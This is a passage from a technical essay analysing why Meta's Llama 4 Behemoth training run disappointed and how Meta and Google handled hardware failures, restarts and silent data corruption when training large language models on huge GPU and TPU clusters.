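Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so Behemoth's 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens imply about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is about 30% more than the forum's figure for Llama 3 405B, whereas GPT-4.5 was meant to be a tenfold increase. Under the illustrative scaling law used for GPT-4.5, 30% more compute lowers the loss by little more than 1% if the design stays the same. Meta therefore needed most of the improvement to come from the new design and data.

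The low utilisation has a similar explanation. Meta trained Behemoth with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which double a chip's peak speed compared with the 16-bit format that is easier to work with. But according to the forum estimate, Meta achieved only half the share of peak speed that it had with Llama 3, because a mixture of experts is harder to train efficiently. Each chip therefore did about as much useful work as it had for Llama 3.

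Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second from each GPU. At that speed, 32,000 GPUs need about 48 days for the whole run, or 60 days if they spend only 80% of the time on useful training. Computing time alone therefore can't explain a delay from April to the autumn.

### The analysts' explanation

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2025 that they believed four things had contributed most to Behemoth's failure: chunked attention, expert-choice routing, data quality and the way Meta tested its ideas. They don't identify their sources for these claims, and Meta has not confirmed them. SemiAnalysis calls Behemoth a failed run, which is compatible with the *Times* report if the run finished but produced a weak model.

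If a design or data choice would also have hurt a much smaller model, the trouble came from the choice being new, and a lab could have found it in a small, inexpensive test. If the choice would have worked in a small model, the trouble came from size, and experience with smaller models would have been a poor guide.

### Chunked attention

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Ordinary attention compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Chunked attention splits the text into blocks and compares each token only with earlier tokens in its own block. For a million tokens in blocks of 10,000, this takes about a hundredth of the comparisons. Patel and colleagues say Meta felt it needed this saving to handle very long texts.

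Take eight words, treated as one token each, in blocks of four:

- **Block 1:** Rosa had nine coins
- **Block 2:** She spent four leaving

The next word should be "five". In a chunked layer, "She" is the first token of its block and can attend only to itself, so the layer gives it no information about who "she" is. The model predicts the next word from its representation of "leaving", which can include information from "She spent four" but not from "nine". Adding more chunked layers doesn't help, because none of them moves information across the block boundary.

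Sliding-window attention, a common alternative, also limits how far back each token can attend, but the window moves with the token. With a window of four, "She" can attend to "had nine coins", and "leaving" can attend to "She". After one layer, the representation of "She" can include the number nine, and in the next layer "leaving" can get the number from "She". Given enough layers, information can travel any distance this way.

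Behemoth also had some global layers, in which every token could attend to the entire text, so information could still pass between blocks. Patel and colleagues argue that there were too few of these layers for reasoning. When a reasoning model writes out its working, a late step may depend on several early results. Once the working is longer than a block, only the global layers can retrieve results from earlier blocks, and the model may need them repeatedly.

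Evidence from the released models is suggestive at best. In April, The Decoder (2025) reported that they did well on standard tests but struggled with long texts. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of Meta's disclosures that shares their title, reproduces results from a test in which a model translates between English and a rare language with the help of a book. When the models had the full book instead of half of it, Maverick's score for translating from English fell from 54.0 to 50.8 and Scout's from 42.2 to 39.7, while scores for translating into English hardly changed. These results would be expected if the models made poor use of distant text, but the first half of the book may have contained most of what they needed. Meta also reported good results when Scout had to retrieve a single fact from a very long text, which is easier than combining many facts.

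If the analysts are right, this fault came from trying something new. It depends on the length of the text rather than the number of parameters, so a small model would have it too. But tests at any model size would miss it unless they used texts longer than a block, and Patel and colleagues believe that Meta lacked the long-text tests it needed.

### Expert choice and token choice

In a mixture of experts, a small component called the router scores how well each token suits each expert. Most labs use token choice, which sends each token to the expert or experts with the highest scores. Some experts can then become overloaded while others get little training, and the chips holding those less-used experts sit idle. In expert choice, which Google introduced in 2022, each expert instead takes a fixed number of the tokens that score highest for it, so every expert has the same amount of work.

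Consider four tokens and two experts, A and B, with each expert taking two tokens. The router gives these scores:

| Token | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |

A takes tokens 1 and 2, and B takes tokens 3 and 4. If token 4 were a different word that scored 9 for A and still scored 5 for B, A would take tokens 4 and 1, and B would still take tokens 3 and 4. Token 4 would get both experts, and token 2 would pass through this layer without any, even though neither token 2 nor anything before it had changed.

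Under token choice, with one expert per token, token 2 would go to A in both cases, because its assignment depends only on its own scores. The drawback is that the load can be uneven. With the new word, A would have three tokens and B only one.

Expert choice causes problems when the model generates text. During training, the whole passage is available, so an expert can compare token 2 with token 4. When the model writes an answer, only the prompt is available in full. The model produces the answer one token at a time, so it has to process token 2 of the answer before token 4 exists. Patel and colleagues give an example where each expert selects from about 128,000 tokens at once during training (16 passages of 8,000 tokens). A server writing 16 answers has only 16 new tokens to choose from at each step, and they come from different users' conversations.

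Training also becomes less reliable. In the example, token 2 losing its expert reveals something about token 4, which the model is supposed to predict. A model may learn to use such hints, and its loss will then make it look better than it will perform without them.

Patel and colleagues therefore say that most models trained with expert choice need to finish with token choice. They report that Meta made this switch partway through Behemoth's run, and that performance dropped as a result, leaving the model meaningfully worse than one trained with token choice throughout. After the switch, the experts no longer received the selection of tokens they had learned from. The analysts don't say how much training remained after the switch, or how large the drop was.

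Meta's announcement describes token choice for Maverick, in which each token goes to one expert that all tokens share and to one of 128 others. It doesn't mention a switch in Behemoth. If there was one, Behemoth's size explains the appeal of expert choice, because an uneven load wastes more computing time when more servers share the experts. The damage came mostly from the novelty of the method rather than the model's size, because expert choice conflicts with text generation in a model of any size. A small trial that included the switch would have shown whether the model recovered, although not necessarily how long a much larger model would take to recover.

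Meta's earlier success was little help here. All previous Llama models were dense, meaning that every token used every parameter. They had no router, so training them, however well, gave a team no experience of balancing experts.

### New data in the middle of the run

Meta had relied on public collections of web pages such as Common Crawl. According to Patel and colleagues, it switched during the run to pages gathered by its own web crawler. They consider such a source generally better, but say the team struggled to clean and deduplicate the pages because it had never tested these processes at full scale.

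Small trials are a misleading test of software that removes duplicates. Suppose a web page has 200 copies in the full collection, and engineers test their software on a random sample of one page in a thousand. The sample will contain 0.2 copies on average, and the chance of two or more is below 2%, so the page will almost never look like a duplicate in the trial. If the software then fails to remove the copies from the full collection, the model will train on the page 200 times and might learn to recite it.

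Changing the data during a run also makes progress harder to measure. Some text is easier to predict, so the loss can jump or fall when the data changes even if the model is no better or worse. Engineers need to test the model on a fixed set of held-out text to tell whether it has improved, as OpenAI did with its internal code for GPT-4.5.

Of the four causes, this one is the most plausibly due to size, though the size of the dataset rather than of the model. Meta wanted more than twice as much data as for Llama 3, and the duplicates only become visible in a large collection. *The Llama 4 Herd* gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, and about 22 trillion for Maverick, so Meta needed vast amounts of text even for its smallest Llama 4 model. The larger dataset might also have caused much less trouble if Meta had kept its old source until the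 new one was ready.

Patel and colleagues also say that Meta didn't train on YouTube transcripts, while other leading labs did. If so, the difference came from what data Meta had access to or chose to use, and experience with large runs would not have removed it.

### Design changes without separate tests

The analysts' last complaint is about research method. They say the Llama 4 team had competing ideas and no leader who decided between them, and put some design changes into the model without proper ablations. An ablation compares two models that differ in only one respect, so any difference in their results must come from that change.

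For example, a lab might make four changes at once, three of which each lower the loss by 1% while the fourth raises it by 3%. The new model would score about the same as the old one, and the lab might conclude that none of its ideas work. With five small runs, one for the old design and one for each change, it would have found that three changes helped and one hurt.

After Llama 3, Meta adopted a mixture of experts, trained on images and video together with text from the start, and used FP8 for Behemoth. If the analysts are right, it also changed the attention mechanism, the routing rule and the source of the data, two of them during the run. With so many changes, Meta's engineers would have had great difficulty working out which one was responsible when the final model disappointed.

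Testing each change at only one small size is not enough, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Labs therefore build a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size, and check at each size whether the change still helps. Patel and colleagues say Meta managed its ladders poorly. Meta did announce a technique called MetaP for choosing settings such as learning rates, and said the chosen settings worked well across different model sizes and amounts of data. Good settings make a fair test of chunked attention possible, but they don't show whether it was a good idea.

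LeCun made the opposite criticism. He said his researchers had offered many new ideas, but the product teams chose what was safe and proven. Both complaints could be true of different periods. The team may have been cautious for a long time, then changed too much too quickly under pressure from DeepSeek's success. The reported war rooms fit this explanation, but no source confirms it.

The size of the run did not itself cause Meta's failure to test, but it made each skipped test more harmful, because a mistake that one small run could reveal can ruin a run on 32,000 GPUs. Meta also had more to test because its choices were new.

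### What Meta itself blamed on size

Meta described one post-training difficulty that came with Behemoth's size. In post-training, a lab first shows the model examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. Meta said it had to overhaul this process completely for the two-trillion-parameter model. It discarded 95% of its example answers for Behemoth, compared with about 50% for the smaller models.

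Meta also rebuilt its reinforcement learning system, which had wasted memory by keeping all the models involved loaded together. After the change, different models could run on separate GPUs at their own speed, and Meta's engineers reported that training became about ten times more efficient than in previous generations.

Meta reported these successes itself, in an announcement meant to impress, and never released the model. They are still the clearest sign in its account that only part of what worked for the smaller models carried over. The general method did, but the amount of data and the supporting software did not.

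### Who had left

Meta's loss of researchers who knew how to train such models can't explain why it succeeded with Llama 3 and then failed with Behemoth. The *Journal* reported that 11 of the 14 researchers behind the first Llama model, released in early 2023, had left the company. But according to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, an entirely different team built the later versions, so Llama 3 did not depend on those researchers either.

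It matters how many of the people who trained Llama 3 were still there for Llama 4, but the published accounts don't give the number. LeCun described many departures, but he said they resulted from Llama 4's failure. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Some of the people who left may have taken the lessons of Behemoth with them.

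### The rebuild and Muse Spark

Meta started again with new leaders. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Patel and colleagues list two other recruits, former GitHub chief Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence. eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* adds Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. Some engineers received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ARY News' *Muse Spark* (2026).

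The new team had an early setback. CNBC (2025) reported in December that Meta was working on a successor to Llama code-named Avocado. The Decoder later relayed that Meta had delayed the model because it beat Google's Gemini 2.5 in internal tests but not Gemini 3.0. Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini.

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, changing the architecture, optimisation and data selection. The work therefore began in about July 2025, the month the *Times* reported the talk of abandoning Behemoth. To test the new recipe, Meta trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law to the results. It concluded that it could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

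The test directly addresses the complaint about untested changes, but only over a modest range of compute. By the same rule as for Behemoth, Maverick's own training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion), not counting Behemoth's share in the distillation. That is less than a twentieth of Behemoth's compute. Meta has therefore claimed a large efficiency gain over a weak model, at a scale where it already knew how to train models.

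Meta describes Muse Spark as "small and fast by design" and as the first step on a scaling ladder. Each generation is meant to validate the last before Meta trains a larger one (Fortune, 2026). With Llama 4, Meta had trained its first mixture of experts at almost two trillion parameters while still settling the design. The new plan separates the risks of a new design and a larger size by testing the recipe before scaling it up.

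Outside assessments of Muse Spark were mostly good. *Life After Llama* reports that it placed fourth on an index of model capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Decoder reports that the same firm found it weaker on practical work tasks, where it scored 1,427 against 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, suspected that its test scores overstated its usefulness and that Meta still lagged in post-training. Wheatley (2026), in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that by September Meta claimed Muse Spark 1.3 had brought it level with the two companies.

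Meta recovered in about nine months with the help of many people hired from rival companies, which suggests that a lab can regain experience fairly quickly by hiring. But the new staff may deserve only part of the credit, because Meta also had more money and chips than almost any other lab and could use its rivals' published methods. Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's size or design, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has since completed a training run larger than Behemoth's, where a lack of experience with size would show.

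## Meta's failure counts on 16,000, 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs

No account of Behemoth names hardware as a cause. Meta's engineers have published figures on how often the company's large jobs broke down on clusters of three sizes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives the number of unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues, also at Meta, give the same kind of count for a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, and an average time between failures for a cluster of 100,000.

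The table compares the three clusters by interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. An asterisk marks values calculated from Meta's figures, using eight GPUs per server.

| | Llama 3 405B | Later job | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 16,384 | about 32,000 | about 100,000 |
| Servers | 2,048* | 4,000* | 12,500* |
| Unexpected interruptions | 419 in 54 days | 678 | not given |
| Average time between them | 3.1 hours* | 2.6 hours* | 18 minutes |
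| Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 3.8* | 2.3 | 6.4* |
| Effective training time | over 90% | 95–97% | 44% |

Llama 3's training run had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or 7.8 a day. With 2,048 servers, that is 3.8 a day per thousand servers. This is a minimum, because Meta used "up to" 16,000 GPUs and may have had fewer running for part of the time. The largest cluster had one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, which is 6.4 a day per thousand servers across its 12,500 servers. If the rate had stayed at 2.3, the cluster would have had about 29 failures a day, or one every 50 minutes.

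The failure rate therefore fell by about 40% when the job doubled in size, then almost tripled when the job tripled in size. The fall is much better documented than the rise.

### From 16,000 to 32,000 GPUs

Meta's average failure rate on 32,000 GPUs was well below its rate for Llama 3. Carrying over all their experience would only have kept the rate the same, so Meta's engineers seem to have kept what they had learned and added to it.

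They also lost less time to each interruption. Llama 3's training had 466 interruptions in 54 days, including planned stops for maintenance. If these interruptions took up less than 10% of the time, each took less than 17 minutes on average. The later job stopped about every 2.6 hours and lost 3–5% of its time, or 5 to 8 minutes per interruption.

The trend also holds for an earlier Meta model. According to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), OPT-175B had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 23 per 1,000 servers a day, six times the rate for Llama 3, though OPT's cluster was one sixteenth of the size. OPT ran on an older chip, and its count may include different kinds of events, but different definitions alone would not easily explain such a large gap.

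Meta probably used the same generation of chip for both of the newer jobs, since both papers list failures of the same type of GPU memory. By the second job, its engineers had more experience with that chip, but they may also have replaced many of the weak ones. Either or both could explain these improvements. Neither paper gives the age of the hardware.

### Which faults went away

The Llama 3 paper attributes 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives this as 30.1% of the total. The counts in its table add up to 419, so the percentage is a misprint and should be 35.3%. The paper's share for all GPU problems, 58.7%, contains the same error and should be 64%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, repeats the 30.1% figure.

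The next table uses the counts instead of the percentages. All its rates are arithmetic, in interruptions per 1,000 servers a day.

| Cause | Llama 3 405B | 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| GPU main memory | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| PCIe device | not listed | 0.41 |
| Software bug | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Network switch or cable | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Communication timeout | 0.06 | 0.21 |
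| Silent data corruption or other numerical error | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Storage drive | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| All causes, including those not shown | 3.8 | 2.3 |

A drop in GPU faults accounts for almost four fifths of the improvement. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific kinds of failure and a policy of quickly removing faulty GPUs. All other failures combined fell only from about 2.5 to 2.1. Memory faults fell by a fifth but became the most common cause of failure.

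PCIe faults rose from a negligible share to 18% of all interruptions. PCIe is the connection inside a server that links its processors to the GPUs, network cards and storage drives. Some of the new faults came from a bug in the storage drives' built-in software that stopped drives from saving data. Others came from GPUs that reported errors. A drive bug can occur in a cluster of any size, so this increase is better evidence of problems with new or changed parts than with scale.

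Some of these changes are uncertain because the two papers classify faults differently. Kokolis and colleagues found that 43% of PCIe errors on one of Meta's research clusters, and 63% on another, coincided with a GPU losing its connection. Engineers might have recorded this kind of failure as a GPU fault in the earlier job and a PCIe fault in the later one. But even if every PCIe fault in the later job were really a GPU fault, the GPU fault rate would still have fallen by more than half, from 1.34 to 0.58.

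The fall in software bugs is less certain, because the later table has separate rows for operating system faults and unexplained reboots, which the Llama 3 table lacks. Adding these to the later job's software bugs gives 0.42, close to the earlier job's 0.49.

### The hunt for silent data corruption

Software handled most interruptions without help. Staff had to step in significantly only three times in Llama 3's 54 days. For the later job, Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that finds the faulty server when a job hangs. GPUs train in many overlapping groups, so one missing GPU soon leaves groups across the cluster waiting for each other. The tool traces these waits back to a data exchange that isn't waiting for any other, then looks for the GPU that never joined it.

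If the job is slow rather than stuck, the tool looks for the GPU that spends the least time exchanging data. The slow GPU starts each exchange last, when the others are already waiting, so its exchanges are short. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even on 32,000 GPUs.

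Silent data corruption took far longer to trace. In a post on hardware reliability, Meta (2025) describes two ways it spreads through a training run:

- **An impossible value.** A chip produces the special value "not a number", which computers use for undefined results. Any sum that includes it is also "not a number", so it spreads to every chip when they add up their gradients. The run stops, but by then the whole cluster has the value and its origin is hard to find.
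- **A wrong but plausible value.** The chip sends out an incorrect gradient of ordinary size, and the others accept it. Training appears to continue, and the damage can take weeks or months to show.

Restarting doesn't solve either problem while the faulty server remains in the job. One remedy in Meta's post is to search for the server by repeating a few training steps on half the cluster, then on half of whichever part shows the fault, and so on. Twelve halvings narrow 4,096 servers to one. But the fault may appear only with certain data or at a certain temperature, so it can vanish during the search.

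In the 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors of this kind caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. They all belonged to one expert in one layer, so the engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tests.

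Meta then built a test that doesn't depend on noticing such a jump. Each server runs a small training job on its own, using the same data every time, with the software set to always produce the same output from the same input. (Normally, GPU software may use faster methods whose results vary slightly.) The engineers compare the checkpoints after a fixed number of steps. A healthy server produces the same checkpoint each time, so any difference points to a faulty chip.

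Meta had worked on this problem long before it trained large language models. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021), which concerns ordinary processors, reported that such errors could take months to resolve. The company now has three general methods for finding them:

- Fleetscanner tests servers during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.
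- Ripple runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days.
- Hardware Sentinel runs no tests, and instead looks for suspicious patterns in the errors that programs report.

The drop from months to days suggests that some of this experience carried over to AI chips, although the cases may not have been equally difficult. The experience did not prevent numerical interruptions, which occurred at more than twice the Llama 3 rate, perhaps because the engineers had become better at detecting them or because the later category is broader. The engineers may also have missed some faults. Meta puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, which would mean roughly 32 faulty GPUs in a job of this size, but the engineers traced faults to seven servers.

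### Was this job Behemoth?

Salpekar and colleagues don't name the model they trained on 32,000 GPUs, a mixture of experts with 2 trillion parameters, but it was probably Behemoth. Behemoth has the same design and size and was trained on the same number of GPUs, and Meta has announced no other model that fits.

The length of the job matches Behemoth less closely. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, the job would have taken about 74 days to reach 678. At the speed Meta announced, Behemoth needed about 50 days to train on 30 trillion tokens. However, Meta said "more than" 30 trillion, and Salpekar and colleagues call this a recurring job, so the interruption count may include repeated or additional training. A second Meta paper refers in passing to Llama 4 pretraining on 64,000 GPUs, so Meta may not have used only 32,000 for these models.

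If the job was Behemoth's training run, Meta ran it more reliably than Llama 3's but decided not to release the model. The job's high effective training time supports the analysts' view that Meta's trouble with Behemoth came from those choices, although it can't rule out errors too small for anyone to notice.

### A failure every 18 minutes

There is much less evidence for the largest cluster. Salpekar and colleagues publish no list of its interruptions and do not make clear whether they measured or estimated the 18-minute figure. Their one test on 98,000 GPUs was short, and they deliberately caused the failure they report from it.

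The 18-minute figure may come from older equipment. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers a day on a research cluster with about 16,000 of NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100s used for Llama 3. At that rate, a cluster of 98,304 GPUs, which has 12,288 servers, would have about 80 failures a day, or one every 18 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues don't say that they calculated their figure this way, and the match could be a coincidence. If they did, the figure would not be evidence of how reliable servers are in a larger cluster.

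This method has overestimated failures before. From the same rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days, Kokolis and colleagues projected a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs. Llama 3's training run, also on 16,384 GPUs, was interrupted every 3.1 hours, even though that count includes software bugs. By then Meta had moved its Llama training from the research cluster to production clusters built for greater reliability. At Llama 3's rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes.

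Even if the 18 minutes is a real measurement, size is only one possible cause. Kokolis and colleagues also studied a second research cluster, built to the same design and observed over the same 11 months. It had 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers a day, against 6.50 on the first. That gap is almost the same as the one between Meta's 32,000-GPU job and its largest cluster, even though the first research cluster had only twice as many GPUs as the second. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that heavier work wore out the GPUs on the first cluster, where staff replaced them about three times as often.

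New equipment could also explain the increase. OpenAI's chief system architect described high failure rates early in the life of new hardware, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs is likely to contain many recently installed servers. The extra cabling between buildings is a weaker explanation. Network switches and cables caused 0.12 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in the 32,000-GPU job, and even a tenfold rise in that rate would account for only 1.1 of the 4.1 additional interruptions.

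The counts therefore support full carry-over of Meta's experience up to 32,000 GPUs, and leave open whether any of it was lost at 100,000.

### Why a larger job takes longer to restart

The evidence that restarts slow down with size is better, because Salpekar and colleagues timed the separate steps at several sizes. After a failure in synchronous training, the job goes through four of them:

1. **Replacing the server.** This can take up to five minutes if the job gives back all its GPUs and asks for a new set. Keeping a few spare servers ready makes it much faster.
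2. **Connecting the GPUs.** This took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.
3. **Starting the software and loading the checkpoint.** The time hardly changes with size.
4. **Taking the first step.** The first step takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and load the first batches of data.

On 100,000 GPUs, the whole process takes up to 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, which is why the effective training time is 44%. At that rate, the job would do only about 1.4 times as much training as the 32,000-GPU job, with three times as many GPUs. Even that is an overestimate, because the calculation leaves out the steps the job has to repeat from its last checkpoint.

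The time spent on connections grew almost twelvefold while the number of GPUs grew sixfold. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains why. GPUs usually exchange data through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. Before training can start, each GPU has to register and get the information it needs to reach the others. In standard NCCL, they all register with a single GPU, one after another. With 100,000 GPUs, the last one waits 100 seconds to connect.

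Other parts of the process grow even faster. The library has to map how the GPUs are connected, and this work grows with the square of their number, so doubling the GPUs quadruples the work. The mapping alone took 10 seconds on 48,000 GPUs.

One fault appeared only with more than 64,000 GPUs, so training on 16,000 or 32,000 would not have revealed it. So many connection requests arrived at once that they overflowed the operating system's queue, and the system dropped some of them without an error message. Meta's engineers discovered the fault by imitating a large cluster on ordinary processors, and changed the software to retry failed connections after progressively longer waits.

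### NCCLX

Meta built its own version of the library, called NCCLX, for Llama 4 and for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. A training job needs about ten overlapping groups of GPUs, one or more for each way of dividing the model and the data. Standard PyTorch sets up each group from scratch. NCCLX connects all the GPUs once, then creates the smaller groups from that full group, reusing the information it has already gathered.

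Meta also replaced the single point of contact with a service that handles many requests at once, and rewrote the slowest calculations so that doubling the number of GPUs only doubles the work. On 16,000 GPUs, the new service cut the time the GPUs need to find each other from 18.5 to 4.1 seconds. On 96,000 GPUs, standard NCCL needs more than four minutes to start. Si and colleagues report that NCCLX creates the first group, which includes every GPU, up to 11 times faster, which would reduce four minutes to about 22 seconds.

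This is hard to reconcile with the 200 seconds that Salpekar and colleagues measured on 98,000 GPUs, since they also used Meta's customised library. Neither paper explains the difference. The 22 seconds may cover only the first group and the 200 seconds all of them, or the slower test may have come before some of the improvements. If connecting now takes 22 seconds, the 10-minute restart should be about three minutes shorter, which would raise effective training time with a failure every 18 minutes from 44% to about 61%.

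NCCLX also makes normal training steps up to 12% faster. Standard NCCL copies data into its own buffer before sending it, and the receiving GPU copies it out. NCCLX mostly sends the data directly from one GPU's working memory to another's, which matters more in a large cluster because messages travel further. A message between two buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. In early tests for Llama 4, standard NCCL occupied about 10 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on each GPU, and Meta cut this by nearly half.

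### Restarting only one replica

Faster start-up shortens each stop, but the whole cluster still stops for every failure. Salpekar and colleagues tried to avoid this by dividing the cluster into replicas, groups of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model. In their test, 98,304 GPUs in four buildings formed 12 replicas of 8,192. When a server fails, only its replica restarts, and the other 11 continue training. Unlike the groups in Decoupled DiLoCo, which merge their parameters only occasionally, these replicas combine their gradients after every step.

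A replica that returns has missed some steps and needs to catch up without making the others wait. For example, three replicas are about to begin step 100 while a fourth stopped at step 96:

1. The fourth copies the state of the model at the end of step 99 from one of the others, while they compute step 100.
2. At the end of step 100, the three contribute their gradients as usual and the fourth contributes zero.
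3. The zero leaves the total unchanged. All four apply the same total to the same parameters, so they begin step 101 with identical models.

Repairing a replica still takes 10 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the whole cluster now stops for only three of them. For the other seven it runs on 11 replicas, and for the remaining eight minutes it has all 12. The effective training time is

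(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

(The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

The stops in the test were longer than three minutes. After the engineers shut down one replica, the others took about three minutes to detect the failure, regroup and repeat the interrupted step. The cluster lost another 100 seconds when the missing replica came back. The total of about 4 minutes 40 seconds gives an effective training time of about 72% by the same formula.

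Two avoidable delays of 45 seconds each explain the gap. A bug caused one by making the replicas regroup unnecessarily. The other came from a system that protects equipment by smoothing out changes in power use, which held up training after the failure on 98,000 GPUs. Meta added this system after the Llama 3 job, when the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts in an instant if all the GPUs paused together. Salpekar and colleagues say they have fixed the bug and found a way to prevent the other delay, but at the time of writing they were still waiting for 100,000 GPUs to be free to repeat the test. The 80% therefore refers to the corrected system, which they had not yet tested at full size.

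How much the replicas help also depends on the failure rate, which is uncertain. With a failure every 50 minutes, an ordinary synchronous job with 10-minute restarts would already reach 80%, and replicas would raise that to about 93%.

Smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure, but every replica needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Salpekar and colleagues settled on 10 to 20 replicas. Si and colleagues describe groups of about 4,000 GPUs, half the size of those in the test.

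The amount of data in each step now varies with the number of working replicas, which could also harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs with small mixture-of-experts models, each trained on 500 billion tokens. Even when they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, the loss fluctuated temporarily before returning to that of an undisturbed run. They acknowledge that the result may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger, but say that almost no lab could afford to run the comparison at full size.

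## Google: from PaLM to Gemini

Google has already used a method like the one Meta tested, in which training continues through failures, to complete a full training run for its Gemini 2.5 models. The company designs its own training chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and writes its own software for them, and it has continued to do both through several jumps in scale. According to Google's published figures, its system recovers from failures much faster than it used to, but the company has disclosed far less about why some of its models disappointed.

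### Loss spikes in PaLM

PaLM, a model Google described in 2022, had 540 billion parameters. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch sizes during training, Google's engineers saw roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. Twenty such restarts mean repeating at least 2,000 steps.

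Skipping a batch suggests that something was wrong with the text in it, but a spike can also come from the state of the model. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly c × x² / 2, where x is the distance from the minimum and c is the curvature, or steepness of the valley. The gradient is then c × x. With a learning rate of η, one training step gives

new x = x − η × c × x = (1 − ηc) × x

If ηc is 0.5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. If ηc is 2.5, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so it overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. The loss grows whenever ηc is above 2.

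*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) includes a two-parameter model whose loss spikes in this way. Its learning rate is 0.95, so training is unstable wherever the curvature is above 2 / 0.95, or about 2.11. When training starts above that threshold, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The parameters then overshoot to a flatter place, where the curvature is 2.01 and training is stable again. The model has no batches of data, so a bad batch can't be the cause. Nobody knows whether the spikes in large runs work the same way.

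Tests on small language models also cast doubt on bad data as the cause. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level, but this only delayed the spikes. They suspect an underlying instability in the parameters and the optimizer's state. Google's remedy also replaced the parameters, by returning to a checkpoint from 100 steps earlier.

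Labs still rewind training runs to earlier checkpoints. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters, fewer than PaLM. That model had spikes throughout training, and 69% of those in the first phase occurred on stretches that the developers later discarded by rewinding. Spikes could be predicted from the size of the gradient only in the last ten steps before they occurred. PaLM's remedy was easy to copy, but knowing it has not enabled other labs to prevent spikes.

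### Faster recovery in the first Gemini

Google's next flagship after PaLM 2 was Gemini Ultra. *Gemini* (2023) describes it as a significant increase in scale that brought new infrastructure problems. The model was trained across several data centres on TPU v4 chips in groups of 4,096. Google split the model across the chips in each group and gave different groups different data. The most frequent communication between chips therefore stayed within a group, and the links between data centres mainly carried gradients.

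Google calls effective training time "goodput" and defines it as the time spent computing useful new steps divided by the total time. Goodput for its largest job rose from 85% to 97%. Google doesn't say which job had 85% goodput, although the same passage compares recovery times with those of PaLM and PaLM 2.

Google attributes the improvement to a change in how training recovered from failures. Earlier jobs had to restart from a checkpoint in storage. For Gemini, several groups of chips held identical copies of the model in memory, so after a failure the job could continue from an intact copy. Google also kept spare chips ready in each group.

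The share of time lost fell from 15% to 3%, even though larger jobs fail more often. If the new job had twice as many chips and failed twice as often, for example, each failure would have wasted only a tenth as much time. Google hasn't published the number of chips, so the actual reduction per failure is unknown.

Experience with PaLM did not prepare Google for every problem it met in training Gemini. Google's engineers wrote that training at this scale "invariably surfaces new and interesting systems failure modes", and gave silent data corruption as an example. They expected it to affect training every week or two. Meta had a similar rate with Llama 3. *LLM-PRISM* notes that silent data corruption interrupted that training six times in 54 days.

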